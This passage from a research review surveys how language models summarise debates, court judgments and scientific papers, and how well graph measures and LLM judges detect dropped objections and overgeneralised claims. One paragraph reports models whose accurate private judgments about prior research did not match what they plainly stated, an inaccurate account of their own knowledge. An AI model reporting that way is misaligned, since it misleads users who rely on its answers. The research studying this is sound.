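An argument that nothing supports or attacks keeps its base score. Cunningham and colleagues give each provision a base score of 0.5, so that arguments can raise or lower it. They give each argument from a speech a base score of 0.2, which had worked reasonably well in early experiments.

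If a provision has three supporting and three attacking arguments, none with supporters or attackers of its own, each side combines to 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488. The two sides cancel out, so the provision's strength is 0.50. If a summary keeps all three supports but only one attack, the combined attack strength *A* drops to 0.2, and the provision's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.488 − 0.2) = 0.64. An evenly contested provision now appears clearly supported. The graph measure quantifies this kind of distortion, which ROUGE and ARC can't represent.

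### Where the strength score goes wrong

The formula works poorly for large debates. One side's combined strength can't exceed 1, and with a base score of 0.2 it gets close to 1 after about 20 arguments, so further arguments barely change it.

| Supports | Attacks | Pro-con ratio | *S* | *A* | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
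| 4 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Suppose the first row describes a debate. A summary with five supports and two attacks preserves the debate's proportions exactly, but it raises the provision's strength from 0.51 to 0.66 and so fails the ε-accuracy test with a margin of 0.1. A summary with four supports and three attacks overrepresents the opposition, but it passes because the strength barely changes. The change in strength therefore doesn't reliably show whether a summary selected arguments fairly.

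Cunningham and colleagues repeated their calculations with base scores of 0.15 and 0.25 and reached the same conclusions about which summaries were better. But the problem remains, because the proportional summary is still off by more than 0.1 with either base score. It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Their three debates contain between 107 and 198 arguments each, but these are spread over many provisions. A strength near 0.50 is also hard to interpret, because it can mean that the two sides were evenly matched, that both had a great many arguments, or that nobody discussed the provision. In one debate, four of the seven provisions whose strengths they list scored exactly 0.50.

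Replies have little effect on the score. In the car-ban text, the trial result has a strength of 0.2. It reduces the strength of the shopkeepers' objection from 0.2 to 0.16, and the ban ends up at 0.42. If a summary omits the trial result, the objection stays at 0.2 and the ban falls to 0.40. The summary still passes both strength tests because the ban's strength changes by only 0.02, although the same omission reverses the outcome in Dung's theory. The omission does lower the pro-con ratio from 0.5 to 0, and it also affects d-preferability-consistency, the measure that was uninformative on real debates.

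The way the two graphs are drawn may also be a problem. In the graph of a debate, an argument from a speech can support or attack only the arguments that came before it. In the graph of a summary, the arrows can run both ways, so two sentences that agree can support each other. DF-QuAD then keeps raising the strength of each in response to the other until both approach full strength.

This could explain part of the Better Regulation result. By themselves, the three supports and one attack in Claude Haiku's summary would give a strength of 0.64, well below the published 0.89. If just two of the three supporting sentences also supported each other, the formula would give 0.90. In that case the summary did weaken the opposition, but by less than its score implies.

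The pro-con ratio is cruder, but for these reasons it is often easier to trust. It is 0.71 for both the large debate and its proportional summary, and loops don't inflate it. However, it gives a passing remark the same weight as a decisive objection.

All five measures also use totals for each provision and never match individual arguments, so their scores would not change if a summary replaced the shopkeepers' objection with an invented one about parking fines. Cunningham and colleagues describe further tests that would deal with this, including one that checks whether each argument found in both texts is on the same side. This test would detect inversion directly, but it needs a reliable way to recognise the same argument in different wordings, which they leave to future work.

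### How reliably models label relations

An argument graph is accurate only if its arrows are labelled correctly. To test the labelling, three coders with expertise in EU politics classified 481 pairs of statements from European Parliament debates as support, attack or neither. Two coders labelled each pair, and the remaining coder settled disagreements.

| Labeller | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.74 |
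| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with extra training on eight similar datasets | 0.21 |

The Claude and Qwen models received instructions but no worked examples. Adding examples helped Claude Haiku 4.5 slightly and made Qwen3 much worse, with a score of 0.45. The Llama model, trained for this kind of task on other data, still did worse than random guessing among three labels. Cunningham and colleagues question whether models with such training learn to recognise arguments or only patterns specific to particular datasets.

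A better model might not score much higher than Sonnet, because the coders themselves agreed on only 76.6% of pairs, with kappa between 0.30 and 0.54 depending on the coders and topic. Cunningham and colleagues drew their graphs with Haiku to save money. At 68% accuracy, if errors are independent, both arrows in a chain such as one from reply to objection to claim are right less than half the time. Errors may partly cancel out in a total over many arguments, but they matter much more to someone who wants to know whether one particular objection survived.

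### Language models as judges

ARC uses an LLM judge to decide whether a summary contains each fact, and many other tests have judges rate summaries directly. Researchers usually justify this by showing that the judge's scores correlate with human ratings. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, found that the correlation depends heavily on which humans do the rating. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated the same 1,600 summaries. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. The crowdworkers weren't answering at random, since their combined ratings were reliable, and the experts predicted those ratings no better than the judge did. A judge 64 times larger did not close the gap. ARC's 0.593 is likewise a correlation with two legal experts, and another panel might give a different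 figure.

Judges can come close to human performance on the narrower question of coverage. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026), a judge's coverage scores correlated at 0.71 with the average of three people's scores, while the people's scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.78 with one another. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two judges with experts on factual consistency and found moderate agreement, at 0.64 and 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, every judge agreed with the human raters that human summaries were more informative and more faithful than the models' summaries, which suggests that judges don't simply prefer text written by other models.

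Two AI judges can give similar average scores and still disagree sharply about individual summaries. *Reliability Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low Resource Abstractive Summarization* (2026) had GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same 1,000 summaries. Their average scores for coverage were nearly identical, at 6.5 and 6.3 out of 10, but GPT-5.2 flagged invented content in none of the summaries and Claude flagged it in 25.5%. Five people reviewed 100 cases where the judges disagreed and sided with Claude in 84% of them.

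A judge's errors on single sentences matter most when the aim is to find one reversed position. *Averaging Bias* (2026) compared several judges with a human annotator on 492 summary sentences. The best judge differed from the annotator on 10% to 14% of sentences, depending on the dataset, and the worst on up to 29%. A judge that is wrong about one sentence in ten will get every sentence right in about a third of ten-sentence summaries, if its errors are independent.

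### Why judges miss what is missing

Sentence-by-sentence checks can't find a lost objection, and LLM judges given both texts are very bad at identifying what a summary left out. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested eight ways of setting up a judge on 500 pairs of notes from medical consultations. Each pair consisted of a clean note and a copy with one deliberate error. When the error was an added or altered fact, the judges scored the faulty copy lower in 79% to 94% of pairs. When it was an omission, they did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

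A likely reason is that an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) had already found that language models are poor at spotting deleted passages, even with the original text beside the edited one, and that the task gets harder when fewer passages are missing. A single objection dropped from a long summary is therefore close to the hardest case. Models did much better when a marker showed where each deletion was, but someone checking a summary doesn't know where to put the marker.

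Rewording the question, taking votes among judges and automatically improving the instructions didn't make the judges in the medical study usable. Having the model first list the facts in the consultation, then check the note for each one, did help, because it could look for specific facts instead of having to notice what was missing. Even so, the more sensitive of the two versions that Fox and colleagues tested caught only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. Medical notes aren't arguments, but the result favours ARC's design, which also gives the judge a list to check. ARC has an advantage over the medical checkers, because its list starts from passages that human annotators chose.

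The most successful use of a judge on arguments so far also relies on a list. *Argument Summarization and its Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Altemeyer, Eger and colleagues, 2025) covers a task in which a system reduces many short arguments, such as those against abandoning school uniforms, to a few key points. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, receives the system's points and a reference list, and counts how many of the reference points the system covered. It does this ten times, and the coverage score is the average count divided by the length of the list. A separate score for repetition keeps a system from doing well by stating the same point in many ways.

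They compared the coverage scores with four annotators' ratings of 126 generated summaries:

| Measure | Correlation across all topics | Average correlation within a topic and side |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.767 | 0.803 |
| Best measure using a trained matching model | 0.541 | 0.698 |
| BERTScore | 0.254 | 0.402 |

The figures for the judge come from the best of nine settings, but the worst still reached 0.725 across topics. The annotators' scores had an average correlation of 0.697 with one another. The judge's higher correlation doesn't show that it is better than a person, because it was compared with the average of four people's scores, which is steadier than any one person's. The comparison with ARC's 0.593 isn't fair either, because matching short lists of points is much easier than finding arguments in a long court judgment.

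The most important limitation here is that Altemeyer and colleagues sort the arguments by topic and side before any system summarises them, so each summary contains only the case for a proposal or only the case against it. A system can get full marks on both lists without deciding how much space the opposition deserves or which objection a reply answers. Running the judge on a mixed debate would require a reference list that includes the objections. If the person or model drawing up that list leaves out an objection, the summary can leave it out too and still score 100%.

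## Tests on legal opinions and scientific papers

ARC's main test on court judgments also relies on a reference list, taken from a human summary. Elaraby and Litman collected model summaries of 1,049 Canadian legal cases, from 122 to more than 62,000 words long, and of 40 computer graphics papers. They used eight models from 2024 that anyone can download and run. These had between 1 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so they were much smaller than the systems behind ChatGPT or Claude.

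Elaraby and Litman asked the models to read each text and summarise it in a given number of words. The limit was the length of a human expert's summary for a legal case, and the length of the longest available human summary for a paper. They didn't tell the models what to look for, because the human experts had received no such guidance either, and a second prompt that asked for the key arguments brought no consistent improvement.

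The table gives the results for five of the models, with GPT-4o as the judge. The legal columns cover a subset of 100 cases.

| Summaries by | Legal: score | Legal: facts missing | Legal: facts wrong | Papers: score | Papers: facts missing | Papers: facts wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.986 | – | – | 0.838 | – | – |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 0.677 | 35.7% | 2.0% | 0.772 | 36.5% | 0.2% |
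| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.676 | 35.5% | 2.0% | 0.799 | 33.5% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.641 | 40.1% | 2.1% | 0.749 | 41.1% | 0.3% |
| Mistral 8B | 0.554 | 46.8% | 3.0% | 0.669 | 43.3% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.451 | 56.3% | 4.6% | 0.674 | 49.9% | 0.7% |

The models omit facts far more often than they misstate them. In the legal cases, the largest model left out about 18 facts for each one it got wrong. A lawyer who checked every sentence of its summaries against the judgments would find few errors but would still be missing more than a third of the important facts. The smallest models did worst, but doubling the size from 7 to 14 billion parameters made no difference to the share of important facts included in the legal summaries.

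These counts depend on the judge, which works through a list of facts. Fox and colleagues later found more support for that approach when they showed a clinician ten medical notes on which a fact-by-fact check and their best judge of whole notes had disagreed. The clinician, who didn't know which verdict came from which method, agreed with the fact-by-fact check on all ten.

### How far behind people the models were

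The gap between 0.677 and 0.986 exaggerates the models' shortfall on legal cases. An argument counts as important in this set if it appears in the expert's summary, so that summary contains every important argument by definition. Its score of 0.986 shows only that the judge can recognise facts that are there. A second expert writing independently would choose some different points and score lower, but nobody has measured how much lower.

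The scientific papers allow a fairer comparison because annotators rated each sentence's relevance to a summary from 1 to 5, and the test counts only argumentative sentences rated 5. People's summaries scored 0.838 on this test, and the best model's scored nearly as high, at 0.799.

The same model may not match people on individual facts, though. It missed 33.5% of the important facts in the papers, nearly as large a share as in the legal cases. Since ARC gives every passage equal weight, the passages with the most facts must have lost the most. Elaraby and Litman give no missing-fact rate for the human summaries, so readers can't tell whether people missed as many.

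### Conclusions survive better than reasons

In the legal cases, the models covered the court's conclusions better than the issues or the reasons. This held when Elaraby and Litman compared passages of similar length, and again when they removed the adjustment for how common each role is. Someone who relied on these summaries would be more likely to learn the outcome of a case than the court's reasons for it.

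Position in the text explains part of the pattern. The models drew mostly on the beginning and end of each case, and conclusions tend to come at the end. To separate the effect of position from that of an argument's role, Elaraby and Litman looked at cases in which at least 80% of the arguments fell in the first or last fifth of the text. The summaries still covered conclusions best, so role seems to matter as well as position.

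Coverage also tended to be lower when the important arguments came later on average, but the relationship was weak. The strongest correlation was −0.37, for Mistral 8B, which would account for about 14% of the variation between cases. For the largest model it was −0.14. Average position is a poor way to detect neglect of the middle, because arguments split between the two ends can have the same average as arguments all in the centre. Position made little difference in the scientific papers.

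When summarizing the papers, the models covered the authors' own claims better than background claims about earlier research and established knowledge. Some of the omitted background claims could matter to the argument, because a paper's case for a new method usually depends on what older methods could not do.

### What happened to the objections

These results do not directly show how many objections the models dropped, because neither labelling scheme has a category for counterarguments. Some objections and replies were probably given other labels. One legal passage labelled as an issue reports that both drivers in a collision claimed damages against each other. Another, labelled as a reason, states that jurisdictional error is not the same as error of law, which sounds like a reply to an opposing argument.

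The lists can also omit objections. In one published example, the applicants asked the court to quash a warrant to search a house for weapons. They objected that the warrant rested on hearsay from an unidentified informant whose reliability had not been established. The court replied that the law permits reliance on confidential informants and dismissed the application. The expert's summary mentions the unknown informant, the legal test and the outcome, but not the objection, so the list would not include it.

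The two graphics summaries that dropped comparisons with earlier work both kept some concessions. One lists the method's limitations, including jagged artefacts at irregular boundaries. The other omits the technique's extra cost but includes the concession that rival models based on anatomy offer higher quality. These are only two examples, but they show that even small models sometimes keep an author's concessions, at least in summaries of 200 words or more. The astrophysics summaries that almost always dropped limitations ran from 10 to 200 words, so length may explain some of the difference.

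*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* uses a list better suited to finding lost objections. The 2025 study examines whether summaries of court opinions written for one side's lawyer include only what suits that side. A model is instructed to list every party's reasoning in the opinion, including counterclaims and the court's response to them, and then to check which items the summary includes. For the warrant case, such a list should contain the applicants' objection whether or not an expert thought it worth summarising.

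Dissents would be even easier to test, because courts publish a disagreeing judge's counterargument and label it a dissent. Nobody appears to have measured how often current models include dissents in their summaries.

### Newer models on legal texts

Larger models from 2025 have the same main weakness on US cases. *Gavel* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) tested 12 of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 100 civil-rights lawsuits. The longest case files ran to about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words). It compared each summary with one by a legal expert, using a checklist of 26 items such as the parties, the remedies sought and the court's rulings. The models received the checklist in their instructions.

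Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but it covered only 55.3% of what the experts had included. Its precision was 66.6%, and 10 of the 12 models had precision at least ten points above their coverage. True details that the experts left out also lower precision, so a third of Gemini's content wasn't necessarily false.

The models did well on simple facts but badly on complicated ones. Gemini's agreement with the experts scored 0.97 out of 1 on filing dates but never above 0.12 on settlements. The top models scored about 0.4 to 0.5 on rulings and the factual basis of the case, which are closer to the argument. Most models also did worse as the files got longer.

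Brevity accounts for some of the omissions. On the longest cases, the experts wrote about 1,200 words on average, while the commercial models other than GPT-5 typically stopped at 500 to 800. Models could find much of the missing material when they went through each file in pieces and updated the checklist as they read. They recovered 28 points more of the experts' content this way than the top five models' summaries had. But a checklist has no word limit, and the models also filled in items that didn't belong there.

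*TriBench-Ko* (2026) instead tests whether models can detect a defect in a legal text that someone else has written. Annotators prepared correct and faulty answers to tasks based on Korean court decisions, including summaries with essential material removed, and three attorneys checked them. Thirteen models then accepted or rejected each answer. GPT-5.4, the best overall, scored 0.933 on items that tested for invented content and 0.533 on those that tested for omissions, where guessing would score roughly 0.5. These scores also cover tasks other than summarising, including picking out relevant precedents, which was especially hard when the defect was an omission.

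In one case, two models accepted faulty summaries of a ruling by Korea's Supreme Court. The court had held a mortgage contract void because a party lacked the capacity to make decisions, and it had rejected the appeal court's reasoning. Qwen3.5-9B accepted a summary that gave the right outcome but left out the evidence of incapacity and the Supreme Court's rebuttal of the appeal court. A.X 3.1 Light, a small Korean model, accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court upheld the reasoning it had rejected. A reader with only that summary could not have detected the inversion. Annotators planted both faults, so the case does not show how often a model would make them in its own summaries.

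### Broader claims in summaries of science

Researchers often limit a finding to certain patients, doses or dates in their papers, and so concede much of what an opponent in court would point out that the study has not shown. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) examined whether AI summaries keep these limits. They collected 4,900 summaries, 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full articles, from ten models dating from 2023 to early 2025. The texts came from leading journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*.

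The coders looked for three kinds of broad claim and counted a text as generalised if it contained at least one. Suppose a paper reports that "most shops in the trial recovered". The summary "shops recover" is a generic claim, which covers a whole category without any quantity. "Most shops in such trials recover" puts a past result in the present tense. "Cities should go ahead with car bans" turns a finding into advice. Agreement between coders was high, with kappa between 0.79 and 0.95.

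Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a generalised conclusion. The table shows how many of the models' summaries of the same 100 abstracts contained one, first after a plain request and then after a request that included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Plain request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
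| Llama 2 70B | 51 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The study's headline result is that the three worst models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. These percentages are increases over the original 20. The lower one comes from DeepSeek's 46 after a plain request, and the upper one from Llama 3.3's 93 after a request for accuracy.

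Asking for accuracy nearly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion overall, and made results worse for every model that received both requests except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of a pink elephant and then can't stop, but they haven't tested this. They tried only one wording of the accuracy request, so another might work better. Asking models to work step by step had no significant effect overall.

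They also compared the models with people on 100 full medical articles that *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors, had summarised. The human summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the human ones. The human writers were experts writing for other experts, so a university press office might have done worse.

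### What the coding counts as an error

The three kinds of broad claim differ greatly in how much harm they could do. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result" in significantly more early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" them. Few readers would draw different conclusions from the two sentences. In another abstract, researchers concluded that a procedure for patients at risk of losing a limb was safe and that surgeons could perform it successfully. DeepSeek called it "safe and effective" and said it had significant benefits. Both changes were coded as overgeneralisation.

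Unwarranted advice was rare, at least among the four older models. After a plain request, they turned a description into a recommendation in only 3 to 6 of 200 summaries, but made a limited claim generic in 13 to 53. Grawitch's *AI Overgeneralizes Science* calls the research careful but recommends some scepticism about its conclusions, and notes that its definition of overgeneralisation is very specific.

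Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader claims. A drug that worked in a good trial may well work in general, in which case the generic statement is true even though the abstract never made it. *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings*, a press item from Peters's own university, Utrecht, reports that the models produce "inaccurate conclusions" in up to 73% of cases. This is a stronger claim than the paper supports, since the study found only that the conclusions were broader than the original ones.

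### Why a lost qualification matters

Evidence may support a claim only when the claim is qualified. One abstract concluded that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes but had no effect on body mass index. Llama 3.3 wrote that dulaglutide is "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in this group.

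In Toulmin's terms, the summary keeps the same datum but broadens the claim, so the original warrant no longer justifies it. A 26-week trial directly supports a claim about 26 weeks. The claim that the drug is an effective treatment also assumes that the benefit lasts, which neither text defends. The summary therefore weakens a well-supported argument while making it sound stronger.

Dropping a qualification from a summary can also hide objections that the source never stated but that a careful reader could have raised. A doctor who reads the original conclusion can ask what happens after six months, or how the drug compares with other treatments instead of a placebo. The summary leaves out the limits that prompt these questions.

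### Whether newer models are worse

Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models generalise more, but their results are mixed. The best-controlled comparison is between Llama 2 and Llama 3.3, because both ran through a programming interface at the same temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. Llama 2 produced 51 generalised summaries and Llama 3.3 produced 89. Claude's count also rose with each version tested, from 19 to 31 to 40. The count for OpenAI's models rose from 34 to 65, then fell to 41 with ChatGPT-4.5. Most of the newer models ran through their public websites, where users can't see or set the temperature. This could have affected the results, because a temperature of 0 reduced the odds of a generalised conclusion by 76% compared with 0.7.

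The evidence that Claude is the exception is also weaker than it looks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT-4.5 had almost identical results, 40 and 41, yet Peters and Chin-Yee report a significant increase only for ChatGPT-4.5. The p-value, the chance of a difference at least this large if there were no real effect, was 0.064 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.047 for ChatGPT-4.5. Neither meets the 0.025 threshold Peters and Chin-Yee had set for this analysis. The evidence is stronger that Claude 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are exceptions.

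Nobody appears to have repeated this test on the models of late 2026, but related research suggests the problem persists. *Generics in science communication* (2026) asked people and language models to rate scientific conclusions, including generic ones such as "the drug works" rather than "the drug worked in this trial". The models rated generic conclusions higher than both laypeople and scientists did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generics for reporting science, while the people clearly disliked them. Models that favor generics may be more likely to drop qualifiers such as "in this trial" when they summarize.

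The most recent evidence comes from models answering questions about research, which also requires them to describe what papers show. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six current systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable, whether anyone had already studied particular research questions. Forty of the questions came from papers too new for the models to have seen, so the models should have answered no. When they said an earlier paper nearly or fully answered one of these questions, an independent check found the description wrong in 34 of 43 cases.

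Many of these errors amount to ignoring a paper's limits. One question was whether a model could use a few of a person's past decisions to predict what personal information they would share. GPT-6 Sol replied that researchers had "substantially" studied this, but the paper it cited had used other privacy settings and far more of each user's history.

When asked to check the papers separately, the models rejected 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. GPT-6 Astra correctly judged 98% of the questions to be unstudied when it had to answer yes or no, but only 8% of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. Across 22 models, the more capable ones made more accurate judgments but also had a larger gap between those judgments and what they plainly reported. In these models, better understanding of a paper did not ensure a better account of it. Summaries may not follow the same pattern, because a summariser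 doesn't have to answer a question about novelty.

Which part of a paper a model reads also matters. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger when it read the abstract than when it read the discussion section. The study tested only one model on a small set of journals. But many papers are behind paywalls, and a model that can access only the abstract may miss the authors' fuller account of what their study failed to show.

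Abstracts in machine learning have become less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) compared abstracts written before and after language models came into wide use, and found that words such as "may", "suggest" and "likely" had become 22.8% less frequent, while assertive words such as "prove" and "demonstrate" had barely changed in frequency. This is consistent with researchers using models to write their abstracts, but doesn't prove that they did. Tests like Peters and Chin-Yee's compare summaries with their sources, so they cannot detect a loss of caution that happened before the abstract was published.

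## Tests on parliamentary debates and collections of public opinion

Scientists usually state the limits of their own papers, but in a parliamentary debate or public consultation, the objections to one person's argument come from other people. A summary can therefore lose an objection by leaving out the person who made it. Researchers have looked for such losses by counting arguments, speakers and unusual opinions, and these counts measure different things.

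### Two debates in the European Parliament

Cunningham and colleagues used their argument graphs to compare two European Parliament debates with summaries by Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. In the table, the pro-con ratio is an average over all the provisions in the debate. "Same side" is the share of provisions whose strength was on the same side of 0.5 in the summary as in the debate, and "similar strength" is the share whose strength in the summary was within 0.1 of its strength in the debate.

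| Text | Average pro-con ratio | Same side | Similar strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate 1, transcript | 0.53 | – | – |
| Debate 1, Sonnet's summary | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.52 |
| Debate 1, Haiku's summary | 0.58 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Debate 2, transcript | 0.50 | – | – |
| Debate 2, Sonnet's summary | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Debate 2, Haiku's summary | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.00 |

Haiku's summaries made the proposals look better supported than they were in both debates. In the second, the average share of favourable arguments rose from half to almost two-thirds, and no provision kept roughly its original strength. Sonnet's averages hardly changed, but errors can cancel out in an average, for example when a summary omits arguments against one provision and arguments for another. In the first debate, only about a quarter of the provisions stayed on the same side of 0.5 in Sonnet's summary.

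The "same side" figures probably make the summaries look worse than they were. A provision at exactly 0.50 has to stay there to pass, so a shift caused by one extra supporting sentence counts as a failure, just as a full reversal does. The published shares are consistent with totals of 27 provisions in the first debate and 15 in the second. If those totals are right, 5 of the 27 provisions passed in Haiku's summary. Many of the other 22 could have failed only by moving off the midpoint, and Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many crossed from opposed to supported.

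The Better Regulation provision shows how fragile the strength scores are. Like the 0.89 for Haiku's summary, the published 0.54 for Sonnet's doesn't follow from the sentences that Cunningham and colleagues list. Sonnet's five supports combine to 0.67 and its six attacks to 0.74, so the formula gives:

> 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.74 − 0.67) = 0.47

That equals the provision's strength in the debate. Sonnet's summary therefore preserved the balance and passed the test if we go by the listed sentences, although the published figure has it turning a slightly opposed provision into a slightly supported one and failing. The graph may contain loops or indirect arguments missing from the list, but either way we can't tell from the score whether such a narrow balance survived.

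The sentences are better evidence. Sonnet's summary has 11 sentences relevant to the provision and Haiku's has four, so Haiku may have left out objections partly because it wrote less. But Haiku could have given each side two of those four sentences, and it gave the supporters three.

These results come from only four summaries by two models from one company, and the model that drew the arrows mislabels about a third of them. The study shows that a fluent summary can make a debate seem more favourable to the proposal than it was, but not how often this happens.

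### Speakers who disappear

In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham and colleagues used far more material: 50 debates from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches by 708 speakers from seven party groups. Five models summarised every debate. The team scored the summaries speaker by speaker with their reconstruction method, then fitted curves to show how the score depended on when a person spoke. The table gives the scores that the published curves imply for summaries written in one step.

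| Model | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Gemma 3 (4 billion parameters) | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that models neglect people who speak in the middle. This describes the two small models well, since they ignored many of these speakers entirely. In the Claude models' summaries, though, the main pattern is an advantage for whoever speaks first, and the last speakers do hardly better than the middle ones. GPT-5 treated speakers most evenly, with a slight decline from first to last.

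The debates averaged about 25 speeches each, so a short summary has to leave a lot out. But speaking order is a poor reason to leave someone out. If a proposal's sponsor opens the debate and the critics follow, a summary that favours early speakers could also favour the proposal. The study didn't sort speakers into supporters and opponents, so it can't show whether this happened.

Speakers of less widely used languages also fared worse. Cunningham and colleagues used the number of Wikipedia articles in each language to roughly estimate how much text in that language the models had seen in training. They expected the gap to disappear when the models worked from the Parliament's official English translations, but it didn't. They suggest that the translations had already lost some content, because the Parliament often translates through a third language.

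The measure may also account for some of the difference between languages. It compares material from an English summary with a speech in a language such as Estonian, and even a faithful summary may match less closely across languages. Language still mattered less than speaking order.

The Claude models' summaries scored higher for left-of-centre speakers than for others. The same was true of Phi-4, but only when it summarised each speech separately before combining the results. Otherwise, it left out too many speakers for any party gap to show. The gap was in recall, so Cunningham and colleagues attribute it to omission rather than misrepresentation.

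The evidence that the summaries omitted content is stronger than the evidence that they misrepresented nothing. Speakers missing from a summary are counted as perfectly precise, which could hide errors about the members of their party who do appear. Cunningham and colleagues adjusted the party comparison for speaking order but not for the length or language of speeches, which might differ between parties.

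Some of the gap could come from BERTScore, the similarity measure the study uses. Deas and McKeown (2024), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, found that a version of BERTScore rated summaries of left-wing views higher than summaries of right-wing views for most of the models they tested. They suspect political bias in the measure. Another automatic measure, meant to detect factual errors, gave a summary of left-wing opinion on the US Attorney General's testimony 0.8 out of 100 and a summary of right-wing opinion on it 94.4, though they noticed no errors in either summary.

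### Unusual opinions in public consultations

A consultation can attract thousands of responses, many of them anonymous, so researchers usually test whether a summary covers people's opinions, not whether it names the people who hold them. The largest such test, *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), introduced DeliberationBank, a collection of 3,000 opinions from people in the United States on ten questions, with topics including tariffs, health insurance, refugees and tipping.

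Another 4,500 people each wrote their opinion on one of these questions, then read an AI summary of what others had written. They rated the summary from 1 to 5 on how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it.

Comparing 18 models on many sets of opinions would have required far more ratings than the researchers could collect, so they trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict the ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.48 with ratings it had not seen, compared with about 0.20 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general models. DeliberationJudge had an advantage because it had learned from 3,600 similar sets of ratings on the same ten questions. But only one person rated each item, so no model could have predicted every rating, however well it judged summaries.

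The 18 models scored similarly on this measure. The best, GPT-5-mini, scored 0.622, and the worst, a very small Qwen model, scored 0.550. These scores correspond to about 4.0 and 3.4 on the raters' five-point scale. Scores rose as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

To test whether summaries represented minority views less well, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways. The table shows how much lower the minority scored on average for representation in the summary, on a scale from 0 to 1.

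| Definition of a minority opinion | Tariffs | AI in people's lives | All ten questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The author believes that most Americans think differently | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 | – |
| The text is unusual for its side or topic | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.036 |

Random groups of the same size as the unusual opinions scored only 0.001 to 0.002 lower than everyone else, so group size does not explain the gaps. But the gaps are modest. A gap of 0.036 is about 0.3 of a point on the raters' scale, and the largest gap, 0.08, is about 0.6 of a point.

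Better models did not solve the problem. Across the ten questions, unusual opinions lost between 0.031 and 0.040 in the summaries of all 18 models. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) compared 13 models on news articles with different political leanings. It also found that larger models were not consistently fairer and that medium-sized ones often did best.

These results are easy to misread because neither definition identifies the side with fewer supporters. People who feel outnumbered may be mistaken. To find unusual texts on tariffs, the researchers sorted the opinions into positive, negative and neutral, then took the most unusual tenth of each group, so they selected the same proportion of the larger side as of the smaller.

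One person thought tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race. In the AI set, another used AI to help ferment kombucha. The people picked by the two definitions overlapped by less than 10%. A summary of 1,000 opinions can leave out the kombucha example without misleading anyone. The study is therefore evidence that models underrepresent unusual reasons, but it doesn't show whether they underrepresent the losing side of an argument.

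The gaps also depend on DeliberationJudge, since no person checked whether the unusual opinions were in the summaries. A judge trained mostly on ordinary opinions may mark an unusual one as missing even when the summary includes it. Comparing random groups doesn't rule this out.

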